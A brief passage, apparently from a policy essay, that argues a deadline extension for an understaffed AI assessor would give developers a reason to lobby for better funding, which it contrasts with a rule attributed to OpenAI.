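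An extension would not help an agency that was permanently short of staff, and it would make delay more expensive for developers. But that expense would give them a reason to lobby for a better-funded assessor, whereas under OpenAI's rule they would lose little if the assessor never had enough people to finish.
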